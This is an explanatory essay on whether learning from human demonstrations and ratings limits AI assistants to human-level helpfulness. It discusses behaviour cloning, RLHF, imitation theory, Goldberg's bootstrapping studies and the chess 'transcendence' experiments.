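# Whether learning from human demonstrations and ratings caps AI helpfulness at human level

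## How assistants learn from people, and what a human-level ceiling would mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text piece by piece, which developers have trained to carry out people's requests. In that training, developers have the system copy text that people wrote and push it towards answers that people rate highly. Each practice has led some researchers to expect a limit. A system may never do better than the people it copies, or better than its raters can recognise. Other researchers expect assistants to pass both limits. The dispute is about helpfulness, meaning how well a system's work serves what a person wants done. Understanding it requires some knowledge of the training and a definition of "human level", which has at least four meanings.

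### The training stages

Suppose a town councillor pastes a 200-page report on flood defences into an assistant and asks for a one-page summary. The assistant's response depends on several stages of training.

The first is prediction. Developers gather a very large body of text, most of it from the internet, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) until it predicts that text well. It works through each text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Training lowers a quantity that researchers call the cross-entropy loss:

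L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, xₜ is the token at position t, and pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. Σₜ sums over the positions in a text, and E averages over texts. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was 1 in 100.

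A model at this point continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Given the flood report, it might write another appendix. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

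So developers hire people to do the tasks. A contractor reads the flood report and writes the summary that the councillor should receive. That summary is a demonstration, its writer is a demonstrator, and training the model to output what the demonstrator wrote is behaviour cloning. Language-model developers usually call this "supervised fine-tuning" or "instruction tuning". The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, but only the summary's tokens count towards it, so the model learns to write answers and not requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in this way. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

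It is possible to say exactly what behaviour cloning aims at. Lambert shows that its loss equals a constant plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution Q departs from another, P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over every possible output x, and the result is zero only when P and Q are identical. In behaviour cloning, P describes what the demonstrators write and Q describes what the model writes. The loss is therefore lowest when the model produces each possible summary, good or bad, exactly as often as the contractors would.

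Next, developers collect opinions. The cloned model writes several summaries of the flood report, and raters, who see only the request and the outputs, put them in order. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts; nine answers yield 36 pairs. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single score r. They fit it with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B:

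P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ converts any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs, which raises the score of the summary that raters chose relative to the one they rejected.

The predictions depend only on differences in score, so adding ten points to every answer changes none of them. The zero point is therefore a choice, and Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations. The formula allows a machine-written answer to score above that. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the same steps to summaries of Reddit posts, and its raters compared machine summaries directly with human-written ones, which placed both on one scale. The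 scale is rough, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time.

The last of the classic stages is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure takes its name from it: reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring summaries become likelier. No person reads anything at this stage. The aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

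J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ]

In this formula, x is a request and y is an answer. The model in training, π, gives each possible answer a probability π(y|x), and π₀ is the model after behaviour cloning. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by the positive number β. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what raters think, and pushing its score too far can make the actual answers worse (over-optimisation).

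This objective has an exact solution, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write as:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the cloned model writes a bland summary of the flood report 10% of the time and a sharp one 1% of the time. If the sharp one scores 3 points higher and β is 1, its odds relative to the bland one are multiplied by e³, or about 20, so it goes from a tenth as likely as the bland one to about twice as likely. In the ideal case, RLHF therefore reweights answers that the starting model could already have produced. This is less restrictive than it may seem, because a language model gives some probability, however small, to almost any text.

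InstructGPT's raters preferred the largest model after RLHF to a model of the same size with behaviour cloning alone 73% of the time. Results from the cloning stage had already suggested that copying people and pleasing them are different goals. With more than one pass through the demonstrations, the cloned models got worse at predicting new ones, but raters liked their answers better.

Developers have since changed how they train assistants. Lambert reports in a September 2026 edition that answers written by stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Human preference data has lasted longer, and the leading companies still treat it as a competitive advantage. Many developers also add reinforcement learning with rewards based on checking the result, such as testing whether a program runs correctly.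 Today's assistants are therefore an imperfect test of what human demonstrations and ratings can achieve alone.

### Four meanings of "human level"

A claim that an assistant is better than people does not specify which people, or whether they work alone. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes four comparisons. Let a be the correct answer to a question, s the system's answer and hᵢ the answer of person i, out of n people. Each comparison sets an upper limit on the system's expected squared error, E[(a − s)²].

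| Comparison | Whose error sets the bar | Formula for the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person | (1/n) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
| Medium | The averaged answer of all the people | E[(a − (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] |
| Strong | The best single person | minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
| Super-strong | The best person on each separate question | E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] |

The weak and medium comparisons sound alike but can give very different results. The weak comparison measures each person's error and averages those errors. The medium comparison averages people's answers first, so one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and then measures the error of the averaged answer.

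Suppose that Ana, Ben, Chloe and an assistant each use the flood report to estimate how many houses would flood in three districts.

| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10 | 20 | 30 | |
| Ana | 10 | 23 | 33 | 6 |
| Ben | 13 | 20 | 36 | 15 |
| Chloe | 16 | 26 | 30 | 24 |
| Average of the three answers | 13 | 23 | 33 | 9 |
| Best answer in each district | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
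| Assistant | 12 | 22 | 34 | 8 |

Whether this assistant is better than people depends on the comparison. Its error of 8 is lower than the three people's average error of 15, and lower than the error of 9 that comes from averaging their answers. But it is higher than Ana's error of 6 and the super-strong bar, which is zero because someone had the exact figure in every district.

If Ben instead errs by the same amounts in the other direction, he answers 7, 20 and 24. His own accuracy is unchanged, but his low guesses offset the others' high ones, and the error of the averaged answer drops from 9 to about 3.7. The assistant now fails the medium comparison, even though it hasn't changed. The averaged answer was less accurate than Ana before and is now more accurate, which is why Cunningham notes that nobody can rank the medium and strong comparisons in general. Which is harder depends on whether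 people's mistakes cancel.

The weak comparison is between the assistant and a randomly chosen colleague of the councillor, and the strong one is between the assistant and Ana, supposing the councillor knows that Ana is the one to ask. To get help from people that meets the super-strong bar, the councillor would need a whole staff and a way of sending each question to whoever knows the answer.

Cunningham regards the super-strong comparison as the most interesting. He argues that a system can easily pass the other three by copying people, because this evens out their errors and pools their specialities, but that passing the super-strong one takes something more. Under his own formula, however, averaging alone can be enough. If one person always guesses 3 too high and another always guesses 3 too low, their average is always exactly right, even though neither person ever is. His argument is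 more likely to hold for questions whose answers can't be averaged, such as which chess move to play.

### Two ceilings

The imitation ceiling is the claimed limit on systems that copy people. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, a system that copies an expert is not generally designed to outperform that expert. The mathematics of behaviour cloning supports this, since a perfect copy of the contractors would make their mistakes as often as they do. However, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) sets out conditions on the training data under which an imitating model outperforms the sources of that data.

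The rater ceiling, the claimed limit on systems that learn from ratings, has a different cause. Two summaries of the flood report might differ only in a single figure, which one of them gets wrong. If no rater looks the figure up, raters will prefer each summary about half the time, however well they themselves write. The reward model then learns to score the summaries equally, so reinforcement learning won't favour the correct one.

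Evidence against one ceiling may not count against the other. Cunningham cites the finding from the work on Reddit summaries that raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters were told to look for. Even at face value, the result bears only on whether a system can beat the people who do the task. It cannot show that a system can exceed its raters' judgment, because the model won by writing summaries that the raters recognised as better. A system could also surpass its raters without surpassing the people it learned from. An assistant that cloned a first-rate hydrologist could get points right that lay raters would miss, and still be no better than the hydrologist.

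Either ceiling might also be a strict limit, which holds however much data and computing power developers add, or only a drag, which means that each further gain takes more of both. For example, if raters pick the better of two summaries 73% of the time, about 20 independent comparisons are enough to tell, with reasonable confidence, which one they favour. If they pick it 51% of the time, the same confidence takes about 10,000. At exactly 50% no number of comparisons is enough, and below 50% more ratings only strengthen the wrong conclusion. If raters are careless or inconsistent, that alone means only that learning from them takes more ratings. The limit is strict only if their judgements carry no information, or misleading information, about the difference in question.

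### Approval, results and tasks that people define

All of this assumes a way to judge how helpful an answer was. One measure is approval, or how good a reader says the summary is. Another is results, such as whether the council made the same decision from the summary as it would have made after reading all 200 pages. The two can differ, because a confident, well-organised summary may please everyone who reads it but leave out the finding that mattered to the decision.

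Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on raters' approval. They noted that the raters were not the customers who had written the prompts, so they might also misread what a customer wanted. A 73% win rate among raters is therefore indirect evidence of helpfulness.

For some tasks, people's approval is the only measure of quality. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and compared the results. Unlike a question about who is president, the choice between the poems has no right answer apart from what readers think. Cunningham makes the same point about the meaning of sentences, which is roughly whatever the average reader takes them to mean, and about content moderation, where a platform may define the correct decision as the majority vote of its paid reviewers. On such tasks, a system can beat the typical reviewer by being more consistent, or beat amateurs where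 experts set the standard, but it cannot be more correct than the people whose judgement defines the right answer.

Those tasks are easy to confuse with ones where human judgement is only a convenient way to measure performance. Most tests of image recognition treat people's labels as the truth, but whether a photograph shows a dog depends on what was in front of the camera. A model that correctly spotted a dog the labellers had missed would be marked wrong. Cunningham suggests taking new photographs of known objects, so that the test could detect better-than-human performance. Researchers found related problems in tests of language understanding. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) traced claims of superhuman scores to faults in the test data and in how the tests compared people with machines. It concluded that the evidence at the time could not show whether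 models were better or worse than people.

The imitation ceiling is still meaningful for tasks judged only by people's approval, such as writing jokes. An assistant could surpass every comedian it copied by writing jokes that people find funnier than theirs. But a rater ceiling takes nothing away from the user here, provided that the raters share the user's sense of humour, because it makes no sense to aim for a joke funnier than anyone can find it.

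Most requests mix the two kinds of success. The figures in the flood summary are right or wrong regardless of opinion, but only the councillor can say whether its tone and emphasis are suitable. About 57% of the prompts from InstructGPT's early users asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions, so a large share of requests had no single correct answer.

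## The case that copying people cannot do better than people

Behaviour cloning does not reward a model for improving on its demonstrators, because the loss measures only how closely the model agrees with them. Suppose a contractor summarising a flood report misreads 450 threatened homes as 400. Training on that summary makes the model more likely to write 400 and less likely to write the correct figure.

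*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves part of the case for an imitation ceiling, although its main aim is to show how models can exceed it.

### A perfect copier is as good as the average demonstrator

Suppose there are k demonstrators, whom Zhang and colleagues call experts whatever their skill. Given a request x, demonstrator i writes the answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each request in the training data goes to one demonstrator, picked at random with equal chances, so the answers in the data follow the average of the k distributions:

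f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

Behaviour cloning aims to match the distribution of the data, f̄. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, it produces f̄ exactly.

Now let r(x, y) be the actual quality of an answer (not a reward model's estimate of it), and let R(f) be the average quality of answers drawn from f. The average quality of the perfect copier's answers is:

R(f̄) = E[ Σ_y f̄(y|x) r(x, y) ] = (1/k) Σᵢ E[ Σ_y fᵢ(y|x) r(x, y) ] = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

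The expectation E is taken over requests. The second expression replaces f̄ with its definition and moves the sum over demonstrators to the front. The result is the average of the demonstrators' own scores, which can't exceed the highest of those scores. This is Proposition 1 of the paper.

The proof shows that a perfect copier is exactly as good as the average demonstrator. This is a stronger result than the claim that copying people cannot do better than people, because it means the copier is worse than the best demonstrator unless all the demonstrators are equally good.

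In the earlier flood example, a perfect copier of Ana, Ben and Chloe would give each person's figures a third of the time. Its expected error would be 15, the average of theirs, so the councillor would do better to ask Ana. Averaging the three people's figures would give a lower error, but the copier draws one person's figure at a time. Cunningham's argument that copying evens out people's errors therefore applies to a system trained to minimise squared error, which learns to output the mean of people's answers, but not to one that reproduces the whole spread of them.

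### What the proof assumes

The result depends on several conditions:

- Each demonstrator is equally likely to answer any given request.
- Every request that the system will later receive had some chance of appearing in the training data.
- The data are unlimited, and the model can fit any distribution.
- The system draws its answers with the probabilities it learned.
- Quality means the average quality of single answers. A councillor who asks for five summaries and keeps the best one can do better than the bound.

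The bound holds even if the three people wrote unequal shares of the training data, as long as those shares are the same for every request. If Ana wrote half of the data on every subject and the other two wrote a quarter each, the copier's score would be a weighted average of the three people's scores, which can't exceed the highest.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* examines that case for two demonstrators, a and b. Let g(a|x) be the probability that a is the one who wrote the answer to request x, and rₐ(x) the average quality of a's answers to it. The copier can beat both demonstrators only if

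E[ (rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x)) ] > 0

For a copier to do better than the people it copies, each person must tend to write more on the subjects where they are better. Suppose a hydrologist and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, and users ask about the two fields equally often. Each person scores 60% overall. If both write equally about both fields, their copier also scores 60%. But if each writes 80% of the material in their own field, the copier scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. People do tend to write about what they know, so this is a serious gap in the case for a ceiling.

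The system's performance also depends on temperature, a setting developers use to control how it draws its answers. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities as they are, and a lower one favours the most probable outputs. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* describes a test with simulated demonstrators, each of whom knew a fixed share of the facts about a fictional world and made random errors about the rest. When a small language model trained on their writing answered at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that share, as expected from Proposition 1. Zhang and colleagues show that low-temperature sampling can make a copier outperform its best demonstrator.

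### How small errors grow on long tasks

Real copiers have limited data and make mistakes, so they may not match even the average demonstrator. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these mistakes can compound when a task takes many steps. In one test, a program learned to steer in a racing game by copying a person. A good driver rarely strays to the edge of the track, so the demonstrations contain few examples of getting back from there. If the program drifts toward the edge, it sees views that were rare in its training, steers worse, and drifts further.

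Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the copier departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability ε in situations the demonstrator would meet. A first mistake at the opening step can spoil all T steps, one at the next step can spoil T − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

which Ross and Bagnell's theorem rounds up to T²ε. With one mistake per thousand steps, the extra cost of a 100-step task can reach about 5. For a 200-step task it can reach about 20, so doubling the length has quadrupled the damage.

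This is a worst case, but some problems do reach it, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. During training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own previous prediction. If it errs 1% of the time under training conditions, their formula gives about 0.5 expected mistakes in a sequence of 10 items and about 29 in a sequence of 100. Language models are in a similar position, because they learn to continue text that people wrote and then have to continue their own.

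Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The copier attempts the task, the demonstrator marks what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the copier trains again on all the data collected so far. For the flood summary, a contractor would show how to continue drafts that the model had begun badly. The copier then does worse than the demonstrator by roughly uTε, where T is the length of the task, ε is now the error rate in the situations the copier reaches, and u is the most that one wrong step can worsen the result if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If people can recover quickly from the copier's mistakes, u is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

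It turns out that plain behaviour cloning often does better than the older analysis suggested. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the cross-entropy loss that developers use for language models. They assumed that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and that one of N policies the model could learn matches the demonstrator exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copier then falls short of the demonstrator by no more than

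8R · log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward available in the task and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear.

The older argument treats every step as a separate chance to go wrong. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that the copier departs from the demonstrator at any point in the task. The two follow the same path until the first departure, so this probability is the same whether it is measured in the situations the demonstrator meets or in those the copier meets. With this loss, the probability falls as demonstrations accumulate, however long each one is.

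Length can still matter if it increases R or N. The maximum reward, R, is the same for long and short summaries if someone judges each summary once as a whole, but it grows with the number of steps in a game that awards points at every step. N grows quickly with length if the model has separate parameters for each step, and slowly if it uses the same ones throughout, as language models do. The table gives the number of demonstrations needed to keep the shortfall below a fixed amount.

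| Demonstrator | Model's parameters | One reward for the whole task | Rewards at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts the same way | Shared across steps | Does not grow with length | Grows in proportion to length |
| Always acts the same way | Separate for each step | Grows in proportion to length | Grows with the square of length |
| Varies | Shared across steps | Does not grow with length | Can grow with the square of length |

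Contractors vary, so the bottom row is closest to an assistant's training. Variation also slows learning, so that halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

The weakest point of the analysis may be its assumption that the model can match the demonstrator exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) drops this assumption and compares a copier's error with that of the best model of its kind. It finds that, for any objective resembling next-token prediction, the copier's error can exceed the best model's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Other methods could avoid this in principle.

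Foster and colleagues' own experiments are similarly mixed. Their demonstrators were trained neural networks, and the copiers had the same design. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't noticeably widen the gap between copier and demonstrator. But the gap did widen in a simple language task, closing a series of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the demonstrator needing a more complex network for longer sequences, which made it harder to copy.

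These results limit how far a copier can fall below its demonstrator, but the target is still the demonstrator's own performance. Foster and colleagues' bound on the shortfall shrinks towards zero as demonstrations accumulate, so the copier becomes as good as the demonstrator.

### What human data leave out

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, both leading reinforcement learning researchers, judge imitation by whether it can go beyond what people already know. They accept that it can reproduce many human abilities competently, but doubt that it can produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas.

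Part of the case for a human-level cap is the claim that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. Running out of data may slow progress, but it is no reason for progress to stop at human level in particular. A system that runs out could stall well below the level of the average person or, on some tasks, above it.

Their other argument is that human data doesn't contain theorems nobody has proved or technologies nobody has invented, so a system can't learn them by copying. That is true, but a mathematician's education also contains none of the theorems the mathematician will go on to prove, and a perfect copy of a working mathematician would prove new theorems about as often as the original. The absence of discoveries from the data therefore doesn't by itself show that a copier would do worse than people, or even that it couldn't make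 discoveries.

Silver and Sutton draw a better argument from the history of science. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in nature, one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions, running experiments and revising their ideas. They argue that a system that never tests what it learned from people will become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

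Errors that everyone shares are the hardest for a copier to avoid. If every demonstrator gives the same wrong answer, then f̄ assigns that answer probability 1, so no way of sampling from it will produce the right one. But everyone alive at the time would be wrong too, so the copier would be no worse than the people a user could have asked. The argument is also weaker in mathematics, where checking a proof doesn't require observing the world.

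### Sutton and Patel on goals

Sutton made a more basic objection in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. A system with a goal can try something, see whether it worked and adjust. In his view, a system that only copies has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say and no ground truth to check its learning against. Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal. Sutton disagreed, because the predictions don't affect the text that arrives. When Patel mentioned that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a system can have the goal of finding a proof.

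A system that only copies people has no goal, so it has no way to find and correct their mistakes. But lacking a goal doesn't cap how helpful the system can be. A councillor, for example, can tell whether a summary is useful without asking whether the model had a goal in writing it.

Sutton came closer to the imitation ceiling argument later in the interview, when Patel asked whether advanced AI systems might pass their expertise on to others. Sutton said that if the teachers are not superhuman, the knowledge they pass on is not superhuman either. This claim agrees with Proposition 1 when there is a single teacher. It may not hold when there are several, as the example of the copier of the hydrologist and the lawyer shows.

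In his October 2025 reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation is continuous with reinforcement learning. He treats each token as a very short task in which the model guesses and is rewarded for how well it predicted the real token. He concedes that this reward reflects what a person was likely to write, not what is true. The comparison therefore doesn't remove the ceiling, but it shows how much depends on the details of the reward. Suppose 60% of contractors would write the correct figure of 450 homes and 40% would write 400. Cross-entropy loss is lowest for a model that writes 450 exactly 60% of the time. If the model instead earned one point for each match with a contractor, its best policy would be to write 450 every time, which would average 0.6 points, compared with 0.52 for writing it 60% of the time. The model would then always give the correct figure,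 even though it learned only from what the contractors wrote.

Patel mainly argues that copying people gives a system a good place to start. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so a system that never succeeds learns nothing from it. Human data make the first successes possible. He compares such data to fossil fuels, which will run out but which people needed to reach something better. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by learning from human games and still became better than any human player. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games and became even stronger.

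Sutton said in the interview that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to do harm, but that in practice it always had, because researchers became locked into it. He and Patel disagree about whether imitation is a good first step towards systems that learn from results, but neither argues that copying alone provides ground truth.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that copies its demonstrators perfectly is no better on average than the best of them, provided that each demonstrator's share of the data is the same for every request and that the model answers with the probabilities it learned. They deliberately leave RLHF out of their analysis, so their result does not limit InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained towards a different objective after the cloning stage. It also does not limit a purely cloned model run at a lower temperature, because that model no longer answers with the probabilities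 it learned.

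## The case that copying many people beats each of them

Decades before language models existed, psychologists found that a simple copy of an expert could make better judgements than the expert, because it applied the expert's method without the expert's slips. A system that copies many people can do better still, because it can also combine what different people know.

### Goldberg's clinicians

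In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed 29 clinical psychologists' judgements of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists had rated how psychotic each patient was on an 11-step scale, using the patient's scores on a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. All the patients already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the judgements against the diagnoses.

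Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's judgements, which multiplied each of 11 questionnaire scores by a weight and added up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced those judgements, without using the true diagnoses, so each model was purely a copy of one person. The table gives the correlation with the true diagnoses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

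| | Psychologists | Models of them |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average of all 29 judgements | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Typical individual | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |

For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it copied. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

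He explained the result with a formula from earlier research on judgement:

r(person) = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

r(model) = G · Rₑ

Here r is the correlation with the true diagnoses, and Rₑ is that correlation for the best possible linear formula. G measures how closely the psychologist's own formula agrees with the best one, and Rₛ measures how consistently the psychologist follows their own. C measures any insight the psychologist has that a linear formula misses.

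For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, and their product is the model's accuracy of 0.31. Rₛ was 0.77, so inconsistency cut the psychologist's accuracy to about 0.24. Insight that the formula missed added back a little under 0.05, bringing the total close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. The psychologists knew things that the models left out, but they gained less from that knowledge than they lost through boredom, fatigue and distraction.

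This is consistent with the proof that a perfect copier is only as good as the average demonstrator, because Goldberg's model is an imperfect copy. It always gives the same answer for the same profile, and a weighted sum of 11 scores is too simple to reproduce how a bad night's sleep affects a person's judgments.

Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgements also removed most of the inconsistency, so fitting a model to the average brought no further gain. The average was much more accurate than the typical psychologist, but four of the 29 were even more accurate. The most accurate model, a copy of the third most accurate psychologist, beat all 29, but Goldberg found no dependable way to identify the best judge without knowing the true diagnoses.

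Later research suggests that the effect is common but usually small. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) concluded that replacing judges with models of themselves improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from medical diagnosis to forecasting sales and the weather. The models did at least as well as the people in roughly four-fifths of the tasks, and their correlation with the right answer was 0.07 higher on average. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. After correcting a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar faults, Kaufmann and Wittmann estimated a gain of 0.23, though they warn against comparing this directly with the uncorrected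 figure.

The same effect also appears in machines that copy physical skills. In pole balancing, a person keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Researchers who built programs to imitate people doing this noticed that some of the programs were steadier than the people, and called this the "clean-up effect". Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, report the same effect in a simulated F-16 fighter, where autopilots that imitated a human pilot kept tighter control than the pilot had.

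The clean-up effect was not reliable. Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* reviewed cloning experiments in pole balancing, flying, crane operation and machining. Clones occasionally surpassed their originals in all four fields, but the methods did not reliably produce a good clone from a given set of recordings, and clones often performed badly when the task changed. In Bratko's own pole-balancing study, the learning program worked only after heavy pruning, which removed noise as Goldberg's formula had, by making the rules too simple to reproduce small inconsistencies in the operator's actions.

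### Low temperature as a vote

A large language model is flexible enough to learn people's slips along with their methods, so the noise has to come out in another way. Lowering the temperature does this. The usual rule for a temperature τ turns a learned probability p(y) into

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ_z p(z)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all possible answers z. As τ approaches zero, the most probable answer takes all the probability. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit.

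Their Proposition 2 states that there is a threshold below which sampling at any temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if always giving the most probable answer would. The most probable answer is the one with the highest average probability across demonstrators, so it would win the most votes if each demonstrator answered many times. The proposition therefore reduces the problem to whether the winner of such a vote is good, which it doesn't establish.

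Suppose every question has three possible answers, and each demonstrator picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 30% of the time. A model that copies them perfectly, sampled at temperature 1, is also right 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it is right 47% of the time, at 0.1 about 90% of the time, and close to zero almost always.

Now suppose that one of the wrong answers is a common mistake. Demonstrators choose it 45% of the time, the right answer 40% and the remaining answer 15%. Each demonstrator is as accurate as before, and so is the copier at temperature 1. But near temperature zero, the copier is almost always wrong. A low temperature favors the most common answer, so the copier's accuracy depends less on how often people err than on whether they make the same mistake.

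Proposition 3 covers a single demonstrator who gives a random answer with probability ρ and otherwise the best one:

f_ρ(y|x) = ρ/|Y| + (1 − ρ) f*(y|x)

Here |Y| is the number of possible answers and f* is a perfect demonstrator. For any ρ between 0 and 1, a copier at a low enough temperature beats this person. Even someone who guesses at random among ten answers 90% of the time gives the right one 19% of the time and each wrong one only 9%. The right answer is still the most probable, so a low-temperature copier always gives it. This is the simplest form of Goldberg's result, and it relies on errors being spread evenly.

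In Proposition 4, the questions fall into separate fields, and each field has one specialist who always answers correctly in that field and guesses at random in the others. As long as users ask about at least two of the fields, a model trained to copy all the specialists and sampled at low temperature beats every one of them.

Suppose two specialists each know a different half of the questions and guess among ten answers on the rest. Each scores 55%, with 50% from knowledge and 5% from lucky guesses. A model that copies both equally gives the right answer to any question a 55% probability and each wrong answer 5%. At temperature 1 the model scores 55%, like its teachers, but near temperature zero it almost always picks the most likely answer and scores nearly 100%.

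People outside their field don't usually guess at random, though. Suppose three specialists each know the answers to a different third of the questions, and on every question the two non-specialists share a popular misconception. Each specialist scores 33%, but the low-temperature copier scores zero because two of the three demonstrators always give the same wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues' proofs don't cover this case, since all the errors in Propositions 3 and 4 are random.

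### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings reliably measure skill. (A chess rating is calculated from a player's results, and under the usual formula a 500-point lead means winning about 95% of the available points.) They trained three models on games people had played on Lichess, a free chess site. One learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300 and the third from players rated up to 1500.

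The models were small, with 50 million parameters, and learned to predict the next character in written records of chess games. They received no ratings, no rules and no picture of the board. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, although one passage of the paper puts the first nearer to 1450. At temperature 1, neither model beat the best players in its data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't do so at any temperature.

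To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate the moves from 100 games by the weakest-trained model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, with most of the gain coming from a small number of positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one, and the model picks it at low temperature.

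Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500 player lacks knowledge that a 2000 player has, and other 1500 players lack it too. In support, they found that players' moves in the same position varied most in the 1000 data, less in the 1300 data and least in the 1500 data. They could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

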